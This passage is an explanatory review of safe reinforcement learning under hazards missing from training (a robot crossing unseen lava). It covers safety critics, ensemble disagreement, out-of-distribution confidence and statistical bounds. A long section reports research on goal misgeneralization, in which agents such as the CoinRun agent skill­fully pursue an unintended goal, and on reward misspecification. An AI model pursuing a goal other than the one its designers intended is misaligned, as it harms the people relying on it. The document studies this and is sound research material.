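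A robust guide also doesn't always keep its student safe at the start of training. In the single-hazard task, one type of student with the α = 0.29 guide began with nearly three times the cost of a student learning from scratch, in the worst combination of mass and friction. Another type of student with the same kind of guide began with 63 per cent less cost than one learning from scratch, even in its worst combination. In the five-hazard task, with a heavy robot on a slippery floor, the robust guide kept the student almost entirely safe from the start.

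*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) has the same aim. It adds pessimism to domain randomization, which means training in many randomly varied simulators, to get formal safety guarantees for the move to a real robot.

The agent could usually notice the change by itself, but only after it has moved. Boult and colleagues illustrate this with CartPole, a standard exercise in which an agent balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. The agent receives the position and speed of the cart and the angle and rotation of the pole, but not gravity or the strength of its own push. If the push is stronger than the agent assumes, its next observation differs from its prediction, and the error grows with the difference in strength. Boult and colleagues were surprised to find that a near-optimal agent balanced the pole just as well under considerable changes in gravity or pole length.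 An alarm based on prediction errors will therefore go off for many harmless changes.

Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, use the discrepancy to block unsafe actions, not just to raise an alarm. Their robot keeps re-estimating its dynamics from its latest movements and predicts where each candidate action would take it. It rejects actions that would bring it too close to a hazard, and widens the safety margin if recent predictions have been poor. They trained it with gravity, mass, friction and two other parameters between 0.3 and 1.7, then tested it with extra obstacles and values from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5. It still achieved good returns with few violations. Kwon and colleagues say a main risk is that people may trust the safety bounds in conditions that the assumptions or the training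 data don't cover. The method also needs a formula for how close the robot is to danger, so it can compensate for a slippery floor near a known obstacle, but not for lava that the formula leaves out.

### Old dangers with a new look

If the source task contained the danger and only its appearance or position changes, the constraint already covers it in principle. The agent only has to recognise it, which is a problem of ordinary generalization, not a missing hazard.

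Knight and Achiam (2020), in *Safely Transferring to Unsafe Environments with Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, tested agents on obstacles that were absent from pre-training. The agents learned to get from one end of a long hallway to the other, with a reward for moving forward and a cost for touching an obstacle. During pre-training the obstacles were walls, which shifted a little between runs so that the agents could not memorise them. Knight and Achiam then replaced the walls with poles, or with simulated people who moved according to motion-capture recordings. These people sometimes fell on top of the robot, so only the first contact with each person counted. One robot, Point, controlled its heading and speed directly. The other, Doggo, had four legs and had to learn to walk.

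| Robot and new obstacles | Cost per run straight after transfer | Cost per run after training from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Point, people | 5.5 | 16 |
| Doggo, people | 3.9 | 2.2 |
| Doggo, poles | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| Point, poles | 1,000 | 0.4 |

Agents that ignored the constraint had costs in the hundreds, so 5.5 and 3.9 are good results for robots that had never encountered people. The agents trained from scratch also had to learn among people. The four-legged robots that transferred from the walls and then continued training accumulated far less total cost.

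Knight and Achiam attribute the success mostly to the similarity of the environments. In all of them, touching an obstacle incurred a cost, whether it was a wall or a person. The robots also saw through a depth camera, which records distances but not colours, so a person probably looked like another nearby surface. The robots received their latest cost as an input, too, and learned to step back after a touch. Four-legged robots without this input were much less safe among the walls. Stepping back works well after brushing against a wall, but it would be too late after touching lava.

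The last row of the table shows that ordinary generalization can't be taken for granted. Point did terribly with poles, even though a pole is just another thing to bump into. Runs lasted at most 1,000 steps, so it was probably in contact with a pole nearly all the time. The paper's explanation is that an agent that has never met round objects can get stuck trying to pass between them. Perhaps the robot recognized the poles as hazards but lacked the skill to avoid them.

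### Black ice, a glass door and a vase

Some hazards are hard to classify. Black ice can look exactly like a wet road to a camera, which makes it an aliased hazard. But it also changes the dynamics, because the car slides on it, and a car that compares its predicted and actual movement can detect this within moments. If the car has a thermometer and was trained only in summer, a temperature below freezing is outside the source range, and the car could slow down before it slides.

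A glass door combines a familiar danger with aliasing. The robot has already learned not to run into walls, and a glass door is the same kind of obstacle. But an optical depth camera may measure the distance to whatever is behind the glass, which makes the door look like an open doorway. Ultrasonic pulses bounce off glass, so a robot with an ultrasonic sensor would detect a solid surface, and the constraint it learned from walls would apply.

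The third example is a fragile vase in a warehouse where the robot has handled only steel boxes, which it has shoved around for months without harm. The robot may well be able to tell from its camera that the vase is unfamiliar, but not that it would break. If the perception software labels every object as a box, the vase is aliased with the boxes. If vases had stood on a high shelf throughout the robot's practice, they would look familiar even though none had ever been in its way.

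The kind of hazard therefore depends on the agent's sensors and history as well as on the object. One extra sensor can let the agent notice a hazard that it otherwise could not.

| Kind | What the agent sees | What could help in principle |
|---|---|---|
| No feature for the hazard (aliasing) | The same readings as on safe ground | A further sensor, or an observer who has one |
| Feature always zero in the source | A reading outside the source range | A check on the raw inputs, and a cautious response to it |
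| Present in the source but never in the way | A familiar sight | A record of what anyone has actually tried there |
| Changed dynamics or powers | A familiar object, then unexpected movement | Training under disturbances, and re-estimating the dynamics while moving |
| Old danger with a new look or place (not a missing hazard) | An unfamiliar version of a known danger | More varied source tasks, and inputs tied to the danger itself, such as distance |

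## How confident the agent is, and how confident it should be

A safety critic returns a number even for ground that no robot has crossed. A classifier that chooses among several labels usually ends in a *softmax*, which turns its scores into probabilities that add up to one. If the right label isn't on the list, the wrong labels share all the probability. Neither model can output "unknown" unless an engineer adds that option.

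The small critic in the running example gave dirt and lava the same risk of 0.02, although it had no data on lava. The robot cannot tell from the number alone whether an estimate is well supported by data.

### Near-certainty and the best constant guess

Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive values unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that, under a mild condition, scaling up nearly any input far enough makes such a classifier assign almost all its probability to one label. The network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region every label's score is a linear function of the input. As the input grows, it eventually enters a region and stays there. The gap between the highest score and the others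 then keeps growing, and the softmax turns that gap into a probability close to 1.

The small critic behaves the same way if its lava input is a heat reading that was always zero in the source task. The untrained weight is 0.05, so a reading of 200 gives an estimated risk of σ(−4 + 10) = 0.998. If the random starting weight had been −0.05, the estimate would be σ(−14), less than one in a million. The robot would be nearly certain in both cases, but whether it predicted danger or safety would depend on the sign of a random starting weight.

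The theorem assumes inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values are bounded. On ordinary images the effect is milder. Hein and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, and measured its confidence, the probability it assigned to its top label. Confidence averaged 95 per cent on new photographs of the same ten kinds, 80 per cent on pictures of house numbers and 83 per cent on smoothed random noise. Complete uncertainty would mean a probability of 10 per cent for each of the ten labels.

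Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a more orderly pattern, in which a network's outputs often drift towards a constant as its inputs become less like the training data. This constant is close to the best guess the network could make without looking at the input. The pattern appeared on eight datasets of images and text, though there were exceptions, such as images altered to fool the network. Their explanation is that training makes each layer respond mainly to the few directions in its input that the training data use. An unfamiliar input lies mostly outside those directions, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer, and the output then comes mostly from the network's built-in constants, like b in the small critic.

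The two findings are compatible because they concern different changes to the input. Hein and colleagues increase the input's size without changing its direction, while Kang and colleagues let it turn away from the directions that the weights respond to, and their theory limits its size. In a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying the input by 1,000 multiplies every score by 1,000, which restores even a signal that had shrunk to a thousandth of its strength. A camera-based robot's predictions are therefore more likely to drift towards the constant, while an extreme force or temperature reading could push a robot's network towards near-certainty. The CIFAR-10 figures look like a partial drift, since confidence fell on unfamiliar images but stayed far above 10 per cent.

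### When the best guess is "safe"

Whether the drift makes a robot cautious depends on the constant. Suppose a fraction p of the source examples are failures, and a critic must give the same estimate c for all of them. With the usual training loss, it pays on average

−p log c − (1 − p) log(1 − c)

which is lowest at c = p. The best constant is simply the failure rate of the source task. If 2 per cent of the examples were failures, the critic drifts towards 0.02, well below the threshold of 0.1 in Srinivasan and colleagues, and the robot goes ahead. If half were failures, it drifts towards 0.5 and the robot keeps off. (Their critic learns partly from its own estimates, so its constant would be the average of those training targets, but that too is low if failures are rare.)

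Kang and colleagues used the drift in a task where the network could abstain. A correct label earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4, and abstaining scored 0. Their network predicted the reward of each option. With ten labels, a blind guess is right one time in ten and scores 0.1 − 3.6 = −3.5 on average, so the best constant prediction of the rewards favours abstaining. As the images became stranger, the network abstained more often, while an ordinary classifier never did.

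This worked because blind guessing had a poor average return on the training data. For a robot in a mostly safe source task, going ahead blindly may have had a good one. If going ahead brings a reward of 1 when it is safe and a penalty of C when it fails, and the probability of failure is p, the average return is (1 − p) − pC. This is positive when p is below 1/(1 + C). With C at 100, a robot with a source failure rate of 2 per cent would stop, but one with a rate of 0.5 per cent would carry on. If the source task contained no failures, the robot would carry on however large C was.

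Engineers can also train a network to report low confidence on deliberately strange inputs. Hein and colleagues did this with smoothed noise, and average confidence on new noise images fell from 83 to 10 per cent. On the house numbers it fell from 80 to 33 per cent, or to 26 with a stronger version of the method. But with both versions it stayed at 76 per cent on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs of other everyday objects, and a hazard missing from training is more likely to resemble a photograph of another object than noise.

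### What disagreement between models measures

An *ensemble* is a group of models that learn the same task separately, usually from different random starting weights. The models should agree where the data determine the answer. Elsewhere, their answers may still depend on their starting weights. Engineers therefore use the spread of the answers to measure epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty that comes from a lack of data.

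Suppose five copies of the small critic start with lava weights of 0.05, −0.03, 0.08, −0.06 and 0.01. Training gives them all the same constant of −4 and leaves the lava weights unchanged. Their estimates for lava range from 0.017 to 0.019, so all five rate it as safe with almost no disagreement, even though their training data included no lava. If the starting weights had ranged from −5 to 5, the estimates would have ranged from 0.0001 to 0.73, which would have been a good reason for the robot to stop. The amount of disagreement depends on the range of starting weights the engineer chose, and weight decay would erase most of it. In a deep network, the later layers may amplify the starting differences, but the source data don't ensure that they will.

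When lava is aliased to dirt, the ensemble's critics don't disagree, because each one receives the input for dirt and returns its well-supported estimate for dirt. A larger ensemble would give the same answer.

The same thing can happen inside the network even if the sensors are good enough. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, then showed it dogs. Its training had never required it to separate cats from dogs, so the two overlapped heavily in its internal features. A standard novelty detector using those features scored 0.537 at picking out the dogs, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They argue that ensembles don't fix this, because classifiers learn which known label fits best, not whether the input is new. A safety critic that has only had to separate grass from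 dirt has much the same problem recognising lava as new.

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) calls disagreement among ensemble members the *visible* portion of epistemic uncertainty. The invisible portion includes errors that all the members share. Across a range of language models, disagreement was proportional to the number of parameters raised to a power between −0.08 and −0.20, so a tenfold increase in parameters would reduce it by 17 to 37 per cent. The invisible portion fell faster, so disagreement made up a growing share of the total epistemic uncertainty as the models grew.

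Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, is more pessimistic about model size. In experiments that included large image classifiers, epistemic uncertainty collapsed as the models became more complex. He suggests that a large network may act as an average of many smaller ones inside it. If each large network averaged 100 independent smaller ones, the spread between large networks would be a tenth of the spread between the small ones, even with the same data. Kirsch recovered some of the lost uncertainty by splitting large models into diverse parts. So low disagreement may reflect the model's design as much as the amount of evidence, and an alarm threshold that suits one size of network may be too high for another.

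High disagreement is ambiguous too. *BCPPO* (2026), which trains several cost critics for constrained reinforcement learning, warns that they can disagree because of limited data or unstable training, and that neither cause proves that an action is unsafe.

### Lava the agents already knew

*Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton, Filos and colleagues, 2019) describes an early experiment on ensembles and safety. Agents were trained on a limited number of maps and tested on new ones. Each map was a five-by-five grid with one lava cell and one goal. The agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 1 for touching the lava, and a run ended without reward after fifty steps. In the harder version, the agent saw only a three-by-three area and had to uncover the map as it moved.

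A standard agent learned to estimate the value of each move and chose the highest. Even after training on 1,000 maps, it still walked into lava on some of the new ones. The researchers then tried two main additions:

- **An ensemble of nine agents.** The nine trained separately, and their average estimate decided each move. In one example, a single member would have stepped into the lava, but the average of all nine pointed elsewhere.
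- **A blocking classifier.** It learned from stored moves which ones had ended in lava. It vetoed any move it considered too likely to do so, and the agent tried its next best move. If the classifier vetoed them all, the run ended.

Both reduced the number of runs that ended in lava, even with few training maps. But with more than 100 training maps, agents that used the blocker reached the goal less often than the standard agent, perhaps because it blocked too many safe moves.

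The same approach helped much less in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs and jumps towards a coin. Kenton and colleagues removed every obstacle except lava and trained five agents on 10, 25, 50 or 200 levels. Neither averaging the agents' action probabilities nor letting them vote significantly reduced falls into the lava. OATML, the Oxford group that ran the experiment, suspects that combining the agents made their behaviour incoherent over time. A jump in CoinRun can take about five steps to land in the lava, and the agent can't change course in mid-air, whereas a move on a grid is complete in one step.

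Disagreement among the agents was more useful as a warning. The researchers combined the mean and standard deviation of the five agents' value estimates to predict falls on 1,000 new levels. Including the standard deviation improved predictions one step ahead for agents trained on ten levels. It helped less for predictions ten steps ahead, or for agents trained on more levels. In this game, a warning one step ahead can come too late to act on, for example when the agent has already jumped and is about to land.

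The agents had fallen into lava throughout training, and Kenton and colleagues assumed a simulator that already contained the relevant dangers. Their experiment therefore tests whether an agent recognises a known danger on a new map, which even simple agents often failed to do. It does not test whether disagreement would help with a danger that was absent from training.

### Tests on dangers absent from training

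In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) removed a danger from training. Their robot learns a *world model*, which compresses camera images into short codes and predicts how the robot's actions will change those codes. An ensemble of models makes the same predictions, and the robot treats strong disagreement among the models as a failure to avoid.

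In the simplest test, a simulated car moves at constant speed and can only steer. It fails if it strays more than 0.6 metres from the centre line. The world model learned from 1,000 drives that all stayed within this limit. Using disagreement alone, the system recognised 95 per cent of the unsafe states and 93 per cent of the safe ones. A simpler measure, the variance of the ensemble's average predictions, did almost as well, with 97 and 88 per cent.

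What the system checked for novelty mattered more. A detector that checked only the predicted codes identified 56 per cent of the unsafe states, because the world model tended to predict familiar codes even for unfamiliar situations. In one illustration, an imagined car drives into a region absent from the training data, then reappears somewhere safe. The better detectors checked each code together with the action the car was about to take.

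Seo and colleagues set the threshold by *conformal prediction*. They took familiar drives that the models had not trained on and chose a threshold that only a small share of them would exceed. This limits false alarms, but it can't limit missed hazards because those drives contain no hazards. When they raised the threshold by 0.3, the share of unsafe states that the system recognised fell from 95 to 43 per cent.

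This test is about as favourable as such a test can be. The car's position was visible and the entire forbidden area was new to it, so detecting novelty was nearly the same as detecting danger. Seo and colleagues also assume that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that no unknown disturbances or visual distractions appear.

In a harder task, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without letting the top one fall off. It failed in 41 per cent of runs with no safety filter, 28 per cent with a filter that had learned only from successful runs, and 20 per cent with a filter that had also learned from failures. Disagreement thus gave some protection against failures absent from training, but training on examples of those failures gave more.

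Most other recent tests change the scene or the task but keep the dangers the same. In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) tested a real robot arm that had to plug in a USB connector without pressing too hard or entering forbidden areas of a circuit board. An ensemble of safety critics recognised 82 per cent of the unsafe runs in familiar conditions, but 43 per cent after the researchers added distracting objects and rearranged the cables. The dangers had not changed, so there is little reason to expect the ensemble to do better with a new one.

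Shithil and Liu propose a single critic that estimates both a risk and the strength of the evidence for it. It recognised 82 per cent of the unsafe runs in familiar conditions and 57 per cent in changed ones. When they gave it more examples from one region, its uncertainty there fell, as it should. But the evidence score is itself a network's output. Training lowers the score where the critic gets the training examples wrong, and on lava, which was absent from training, the score would be another extrapolation.

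*Coherent Moment Propagation* (2026) tests uncertainty scores on nine robot tasks held back from training. The alarm threshold for each task came from 20 runs of that task, so somebody had to try a new task before the alarm could work on it. In the paper's other tests, where objects and the robot's hand started in unusual positions, ensembles gave the best warnings.

### What a clean record warrants

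Suppose a robot completes 300 episodes (full runs of its task) without meeting a hazard, and each episode has the same independent chance p of containing one. The probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5 per cent gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099

or about 1 per cent. This is the 95 per cent upper bound. If the true rate were any higher, a record this clean would occur less than one time in twenty. For n clean episodes, the bound is roughly 3/n.

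| True rate per episode | Chance that 300 episodes are clean | Chance of a hazard within 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 99.996% |
| 0.3% | 41% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 74% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 97% | 9.5% |

If the hazard rate is at the upper bound, a robot that runs 1,000 more episodes is practically certain to meet a hazard, and should expect about ten. The true rate may be far lower, but the robot can't establish that from its record. A hazard is likely even without assuming the worst. If every rate between 0 and 1 seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance of at least one hazard in the next 1,000 episodes would be 1,000/1,301, or 77 per cent. The robot would need about 58,000 clean episodes to be 95 per cent confident that this chance is below 5 per cent.

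The same formula works for a single terrain. After 10,000 steps on dirt without an accident, the upper bound on the risk per step is 0.03 per cent. The critic's estimate for lava was 0.02, but the agent has taken no steps there. Since (1 − p)⁰ equals 1 for every p, the data are consistent with any risk from 0 to 1.

Another estimate is possible when the source task does contain hazards. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. Suppose a robot has had 500 encounters with hazards, and 10 of them were with kinds it met only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next encounter will be with a new kind is 10/500, or 2 per cent. This is because, if the 500 encounters are shuffled, the last one is of a kind absent from the other 499 exactly when its kind occurs only once in the whole record, and the chance of that is 10 in 500.

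At 2 per cent per encounter, the chance of meeting at least one new kind in the next 100 encounters is 87 per cent. The 2 per cent figure is rough because it rests on a count of only 10, and it could easily be 1 or 3 per cent. It also depends on how hazards are sorted into kinds, and it doesn't measure how bad the new ones will be. The estimate fails in the running example. If all 500 encounters were with grass, no kind occurs exactly once, so the estimated chance of a new kind is zero.

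Both calculations assume that episodes in the target task come from the same distribution as those in the source task. Engineers often break this assumption on purpose when they make a training area safe. If they put a gate across the staircase, 300 episodes without a fall are evidence that the gate works, but they provide little evidence about how often the agent would fall in a building with open stairs.

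Let u be the share of target episodes with conditions that the source task excluded. In the other episodes the bound of 1 per cent still holds, but in these the source data allow any rate up to 100 per cent. The overall bound is therefore

(1 − u) × 0.01 + u

With u at 5 per cent, this comes to about 6 per cent per episode, mostly because of u. More practice in the source task can shrink only the first term. u can't be determined from the source record, so somebody has to estimate it from the target task, for example by walking through the building and counting the open staircases.

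## How a missing hazard differs from goal misgeneralization

A robot that had no safety violations in the source task might later walk into lava because it learned the wrong goal. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues an unintended goal. Many missing hazards fit the formal definition. But the main remedy for goal misgeneralization is to rearrange the training environment so that the right and wrong goals lead to different behavior, which doesn't teach the robot to avoid lava if the environment still contains none.

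### Wrong goals and lost skills

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that has learned to maximise a reward R and then moves to a setting unlike its training. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent still acts capably but earns little reward under R because it appears to optimise a different reward, R′. If the agent no longer does anything sensible, the failure is called *capability misgeneralization*.

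One test for telling the two apart compares two explanations of the agent's path: that the agent chose its actions to maximise some reward, or that it mechanically followed a fixed rule. On artificial paths through a 20-by-20 grid, the test assigned a 99.99 per cent probability of being goal-directed to a policy that kept taking the shortest way to where the goal used to be. It assigned 7 per cent to a policy that had memorised one path and moved at random everywhere else.

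In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues add the condition that the agent must be able to achieve the intended goal in the new setting. If an agent breaks down because its observations are flipped, they count that as capability misgeneralization.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, write the definition as a formula. Let π be the agent's policy, and let π_R and π_R′ be policies that maximise R and R′. Goal misgeneralization occurs if there is a reward R′ such that

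in training: π ≈ π_R′ ≈ π_R

in the new setting: π ≈ π_R′, but π_R′ ≉ π_R

So the agent behaves like a maximiser of R′ in both settings, but only in training is this also what R asks for.

### The coin at the end of the level

The standard example of goal misgeneralization comes from the video game CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels. The only reward was 10 points for getting the coin, which always lay at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When they tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random place, it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

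The agent still picked up many coins by accident. When Armstrong and colleagues repeated the experiment, their agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 test levels. A simple script that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues suggest the agent did slightly better because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. In one level, the agent jumped against the right-hand wall over and over, with the coin visible behind it.

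"Run to the right" and "run to the wall" would both explain this behaviour, so Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent passed through the wall all 114 times it got there, which supports "run to the right". But the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, and in 950 images the coin made no discernible difference to those values. So even a single agent may not have one specific wrong goal.

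The CoinRun agent encountered lava throughout its training and avoided it while heading to the wrong place. The robot in the running example heads to the right place but crosses lava, which it has never encountered before.

### The case for calling it a wrong goal

Let R be the robot's reward, including the penalty of 100 for touching lava, and let R′ be the same reward without that penalty. The robot must avoid grass under both rewards.

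| Map | Route | Return under R | Return under R′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Dirt | −6 | −6 |
| Source | Long dirt | −8 | −8 |
| Target | Lava shortcut | −104 | −4 |
| Target | Dirt | −6 | −6 |

On the source map, the dirt route is better under both rewards. On the target map, the dirt route is better under R, but the lava shortcut is better under R′, and the robot takes the shortcut. This case fits Armstrong and colleagues' formula exactly. It also meets Langosco and colleagues' definition, because the robot heads purposefully for its destination but earns a low return of −104.

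A theorem about goal misgeneralization also applies to the robot. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call a training level *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the wrong goal is also best for the right one. All other levels are distinguishing and can expose an agent with the wrong goal. If returns lie between 0 and 1, and at most a fraction ε of the training levels are distinguishing, then some policy that pursues the wrong goal comes within ε of the best possible training return. For R and R′, every map without lava is non-distinguishing, so ε can be zero. A robot that ignores lava can therefore get a perfect score in the source task.

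### Where the case breaks down

**The lava penalty has to belong to R.** Langosco and colleagues separate goal misgeneralization from *reward misspecification*, in which the agent does something unintended that nevertheless scores highly on the reward function. If the designer never wrote a penalty for lava, the robot's shortcut scores −4, the best available, so the fault lies in the reward. If the designer did write one, the shortcut scores −104 and counts as goal misgeneralization. But the penalty never applied in the source task, so the robot had the same training in both cases. Which name the failure gets depends on a line of code that never ran. (As *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes, an agent can also suffer from both problems at once.)

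**Goal misgeneralization requires the robot to keep its skills.** Suppose that reaching the goal earns 20 points, and that lava destroys the robot after two steps instead of carrying a 100-point penalty. The robot expects 16 points from the shortcut and 14 from the dirt route, so it takes the shortcut and gets −2. Even without a penalty for lava, the dirt route was the better choice, so the robot isn't maximising R′ either. It mispredicted the results of its actions, which is a capability failure. Langosco and colleagues likewise count an agent in their game as a capability failure if it dies before reaching the coin or the end.

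**Goal misgeneralization requires that the robot be capable of the intended goal.** A robot whose sensors can't tell lava from dirt can't steer around lava, so its accident is not goal misgeneralization under Shah and colleagues' definition. They take the same view in an example about booking flights, where an agent that lacks a relevant feature counts as not capable.

**R′ has to be the robot's goal in some meaningful sense.** Any behaviour maximises *some* reward, such as one that gives a point for each action the agent happens to take, so it is easy to find a reward that fits. The test with the two explanations is stricter because it starts from a fixed list of candidate goals. In the grid experiment, each candidate rewarded reaching one particular square. If a robot crossed lava, the test would identify the square it was supposed to reach. The test could only identify a wrong goal if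 the experimenter had included lava penalties in the list.

This last point suggests a reply to the whole argument, that the robot has the right goal and only lacks a limit on how to reach it. In a constrained Markov decision process, its reward is correct and its cost function is incomplete. This is a natural description of the accident, but on its own it does little to separate a missing hazard from goal misgeneralization. The usual algorithms merge reward and cost into one number during training, so a limit on the means can always be rewritten as part of the goal. A firmer difference is why the training data leave the reward undetermined.

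### Identical columns and a column of zeros

Imagine a version of CoinRun in which no training level has lava, and in which touching lava costs 100 points without ending the level. Suppose the agent estimates the reward of a run from three features:

reward = w_coin · coin + w_end · end + w_lava · lava

Each feature is 1 if the agent touched the thing in question and 0 if it didn't. The true weights are 10, 0 and −100.

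| Run | Coin | End | Lava | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, success | 1 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Training, stuck halfway | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Test, runs past the coin to the end | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Test, crosses lava to a coin at the end | 1 | 1 | 1 | −90 |

In the training rows, the columns for the coin and the end are identical. The data therefore fix only the sum of the two weights, w_coin + w_end = 10. The weights could be 10 and 0, or 0 and 10, or 5 and 5. The lava column contains only zeros, so w_lava can be anything at all. Every set of weights that fits the training data has the form

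(w_coin, w_end, w_lava) = (10 − a, a, b)

for some numbers a and b. The predicted reward for running past the coin is a, and for crossing lava to the coin it is 10 + b.

The learning algorithm then determines a and b. If gradient descent starts with all weights at zero and minimises the squared error, the weights for the coin and the end receive identical updates and finish at 5 each, which is half the coin's proper value. The lava weight receives no updates and stays at 0, so the agent assigns no penalty to lava.

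Dividing the value between the coin and the end is a reasonable hedge, and Armstrong and colleagues tried something similar. Their method, a proprietary algorithm called ACE, recorded images from 50 new levels without information about rewards. It then produced two candidate rewards, one for getting the coin and one for going right. An agent that maximised the average of the two got the coin in 65.42 per cent of test levels. After a person picked the right candidate from two pictures, the rate rose to 71.70 per cent. These are the developers' own results on a single game.

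The weights for the coin and the end must together account for the 10 points, so a higher weight for one means a lower weight for the other. Lava was absent from the training data, so the data don't limit the size of its weight or determine whether it is positive or negative.

### What follows for remedies

To separate the coin from the end, a designer has to show the agent one without the other. In the linear model, a single run that reaches the end without the coin and earns nothing is enough. It sets w_end to 0 and w_coin to 10 but leaves w_lava undetermined. A single run that crosses lava to a coin at the end and scores −90 sets w_lava to −100 but leaves the coin and the end confounded.

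Neural networks need more than one example. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved CoinRun agents. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents on simpler mazes and varied the share of levels that distinguished the intended goal from the wrong one, starting from zero. In two of their three environments, ordinary training led to the wrong goal until that share reached about 10 per cent. In the third, about 1 per cent was enough.

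They also tested training methods in which an adversary picks levels where the agent has high *regret*, meaning its return falls far short of the best possible. In a maze where the cheese was usually in the top left corner, all of these methods led to the right goal even when only 1 per cent of the levels were distinguishing levels. On the robot's target map, the regret is −6 − (−104) = 98, so such an adversary would pick that map at once if it could.

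An adversary that can only choose among existing levels can't help if none of them are distinguishing. One method that can also edit levels at random prevented goal misgeneralization even when none of the initial levels were distinguishing, provided that its edits could create such levels. For the cheese, moving an object already in the maze is enough. But rearranging grass and dirt can't produce lava, so someone would have to add lava tiles and their penalty to the editor. If developers have no access to distinguishing levels, Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to other approaches, such as letting the agent ask an expert.

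Someone reading the training data could find an ambiguous goal there, but would need outside knowledge to identify a missing hazard. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo sample runs of an agent in a maze where the cheese was always in or near the upper right corner. In 80 per cent of queries, the model identified the cheese and its location as indistinguishable, which it could do because both appeared in the runs. A language model might also suggest lava as a danger, but it would need general knowledge to do so, because none of the runs contains any.

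Finding the confusion was not always enough to fix it. GPT-4 compared pairs of runs in mazes with the cheese in random places, and the agent then continued training in the original mazes with a new reward based on GPT-4's preferences. This helped for most sizes of the region where the cheese could appear, but not when the cheese was always in exactly the same spot, because a reward for finding the cheese and a reward for reaching the corner still scored the same runs higher.

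Research on image classifiers makes a similar distinction. In *OoD-Bench*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2021) distinguish *correlation shift*, in which familiar features go with different labels than before, from *diversity shift*, in which features appear that were absent from the training data. One example of correlation shift is a set of handwritten digits in which colour is a strong clue to a digit's label in training, but the link is reversed in testing. Most of the special training methods they tried beat ordinary training on at most one kind of shift. On the datasets dominated by diversity shift, only 3 of 15 methods ranked above ordinary training. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) still uses the same two categories.

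Lava is a harder problem than the diversity shift Ye and colleagues describe. They assume that the features that determine the label occur in both training and testing, and that only incidental features, such as the background, may be new. They say this makes generalization possible. Lava breaks the assumption because it determines the cost but was absent from training.

Inverse reward design, which the next section describes, deals with both kinds of free weight by one method.

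### Noticing the failure, and how the harm happens

Goal misgeneralization can occur when every input is familiar. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, agents earned a reward for each chest they opened, and each chest used up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so agents needed every key to earn the most reward. The test mazes contained the same objects but had twice as many keys as chests. Agents routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless.

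The alarm for readings outside their training range would go off for lava, but not for an agent that runs past a coin to the end of a level. A better alarm would check for new combinations of readings. In the linear model, the data determine the reward of a new run only if its row is a weighted sum of the training rows. Neither test row in the table is such a sum, so this check would flag both. But the check needs a list of the right features, which a camera doesn't supply. It would also miss lava that the sensors can't tell from dirt, because no column would record the difference.

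The two failures also cause harm differently. An agent with a high weight on the end of the level will steer towards the end from wherever it starts, whereas a robot with a lava weight of zero touches lava only if it lies on the way. If one lava tile is placed at random on a map of 100 tiles, a route of 10 tiles will cross it 10 per cent of the time. But real hazards are not placed at random. A shortcut may be empty because everybody else knows to avoid it, and a robot that looks for short routes will find it.

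Langosco and colleagues consider goal misgeneralization potentially more dangerous than capability failures, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can reach arbitrarily bad states, while an incapable one only causes accidents. Missing hazards fall between the two, because the harm is accidental but skill doesn't protect against it. A skilled robot may reach a remote patch of lava that a clumsy one never would.

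### A blue hazard after red ones

Suppose every hazard in the source task was both red and hot, and the robot learned to avoid red things. In the target task, it meets a hot blue pipe. The pipe is dangerous for the same reason as the old hazards, but redness and heat always occurred together in the source data, so the robot could not learn from it which one mattered. This is the same problem as in CoinRun, except that it affects a constraint instead of a goal. Including a few objects in the source data that were hot but not red, or red but not hot, would have solved it.

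If the pipe were instead a blue electric cable that is cold to the touch, the cable would be a missing hazard. Nothing in the source task carried a current, so the column for current is all zeros. Training on hot objects in more colours would not help.

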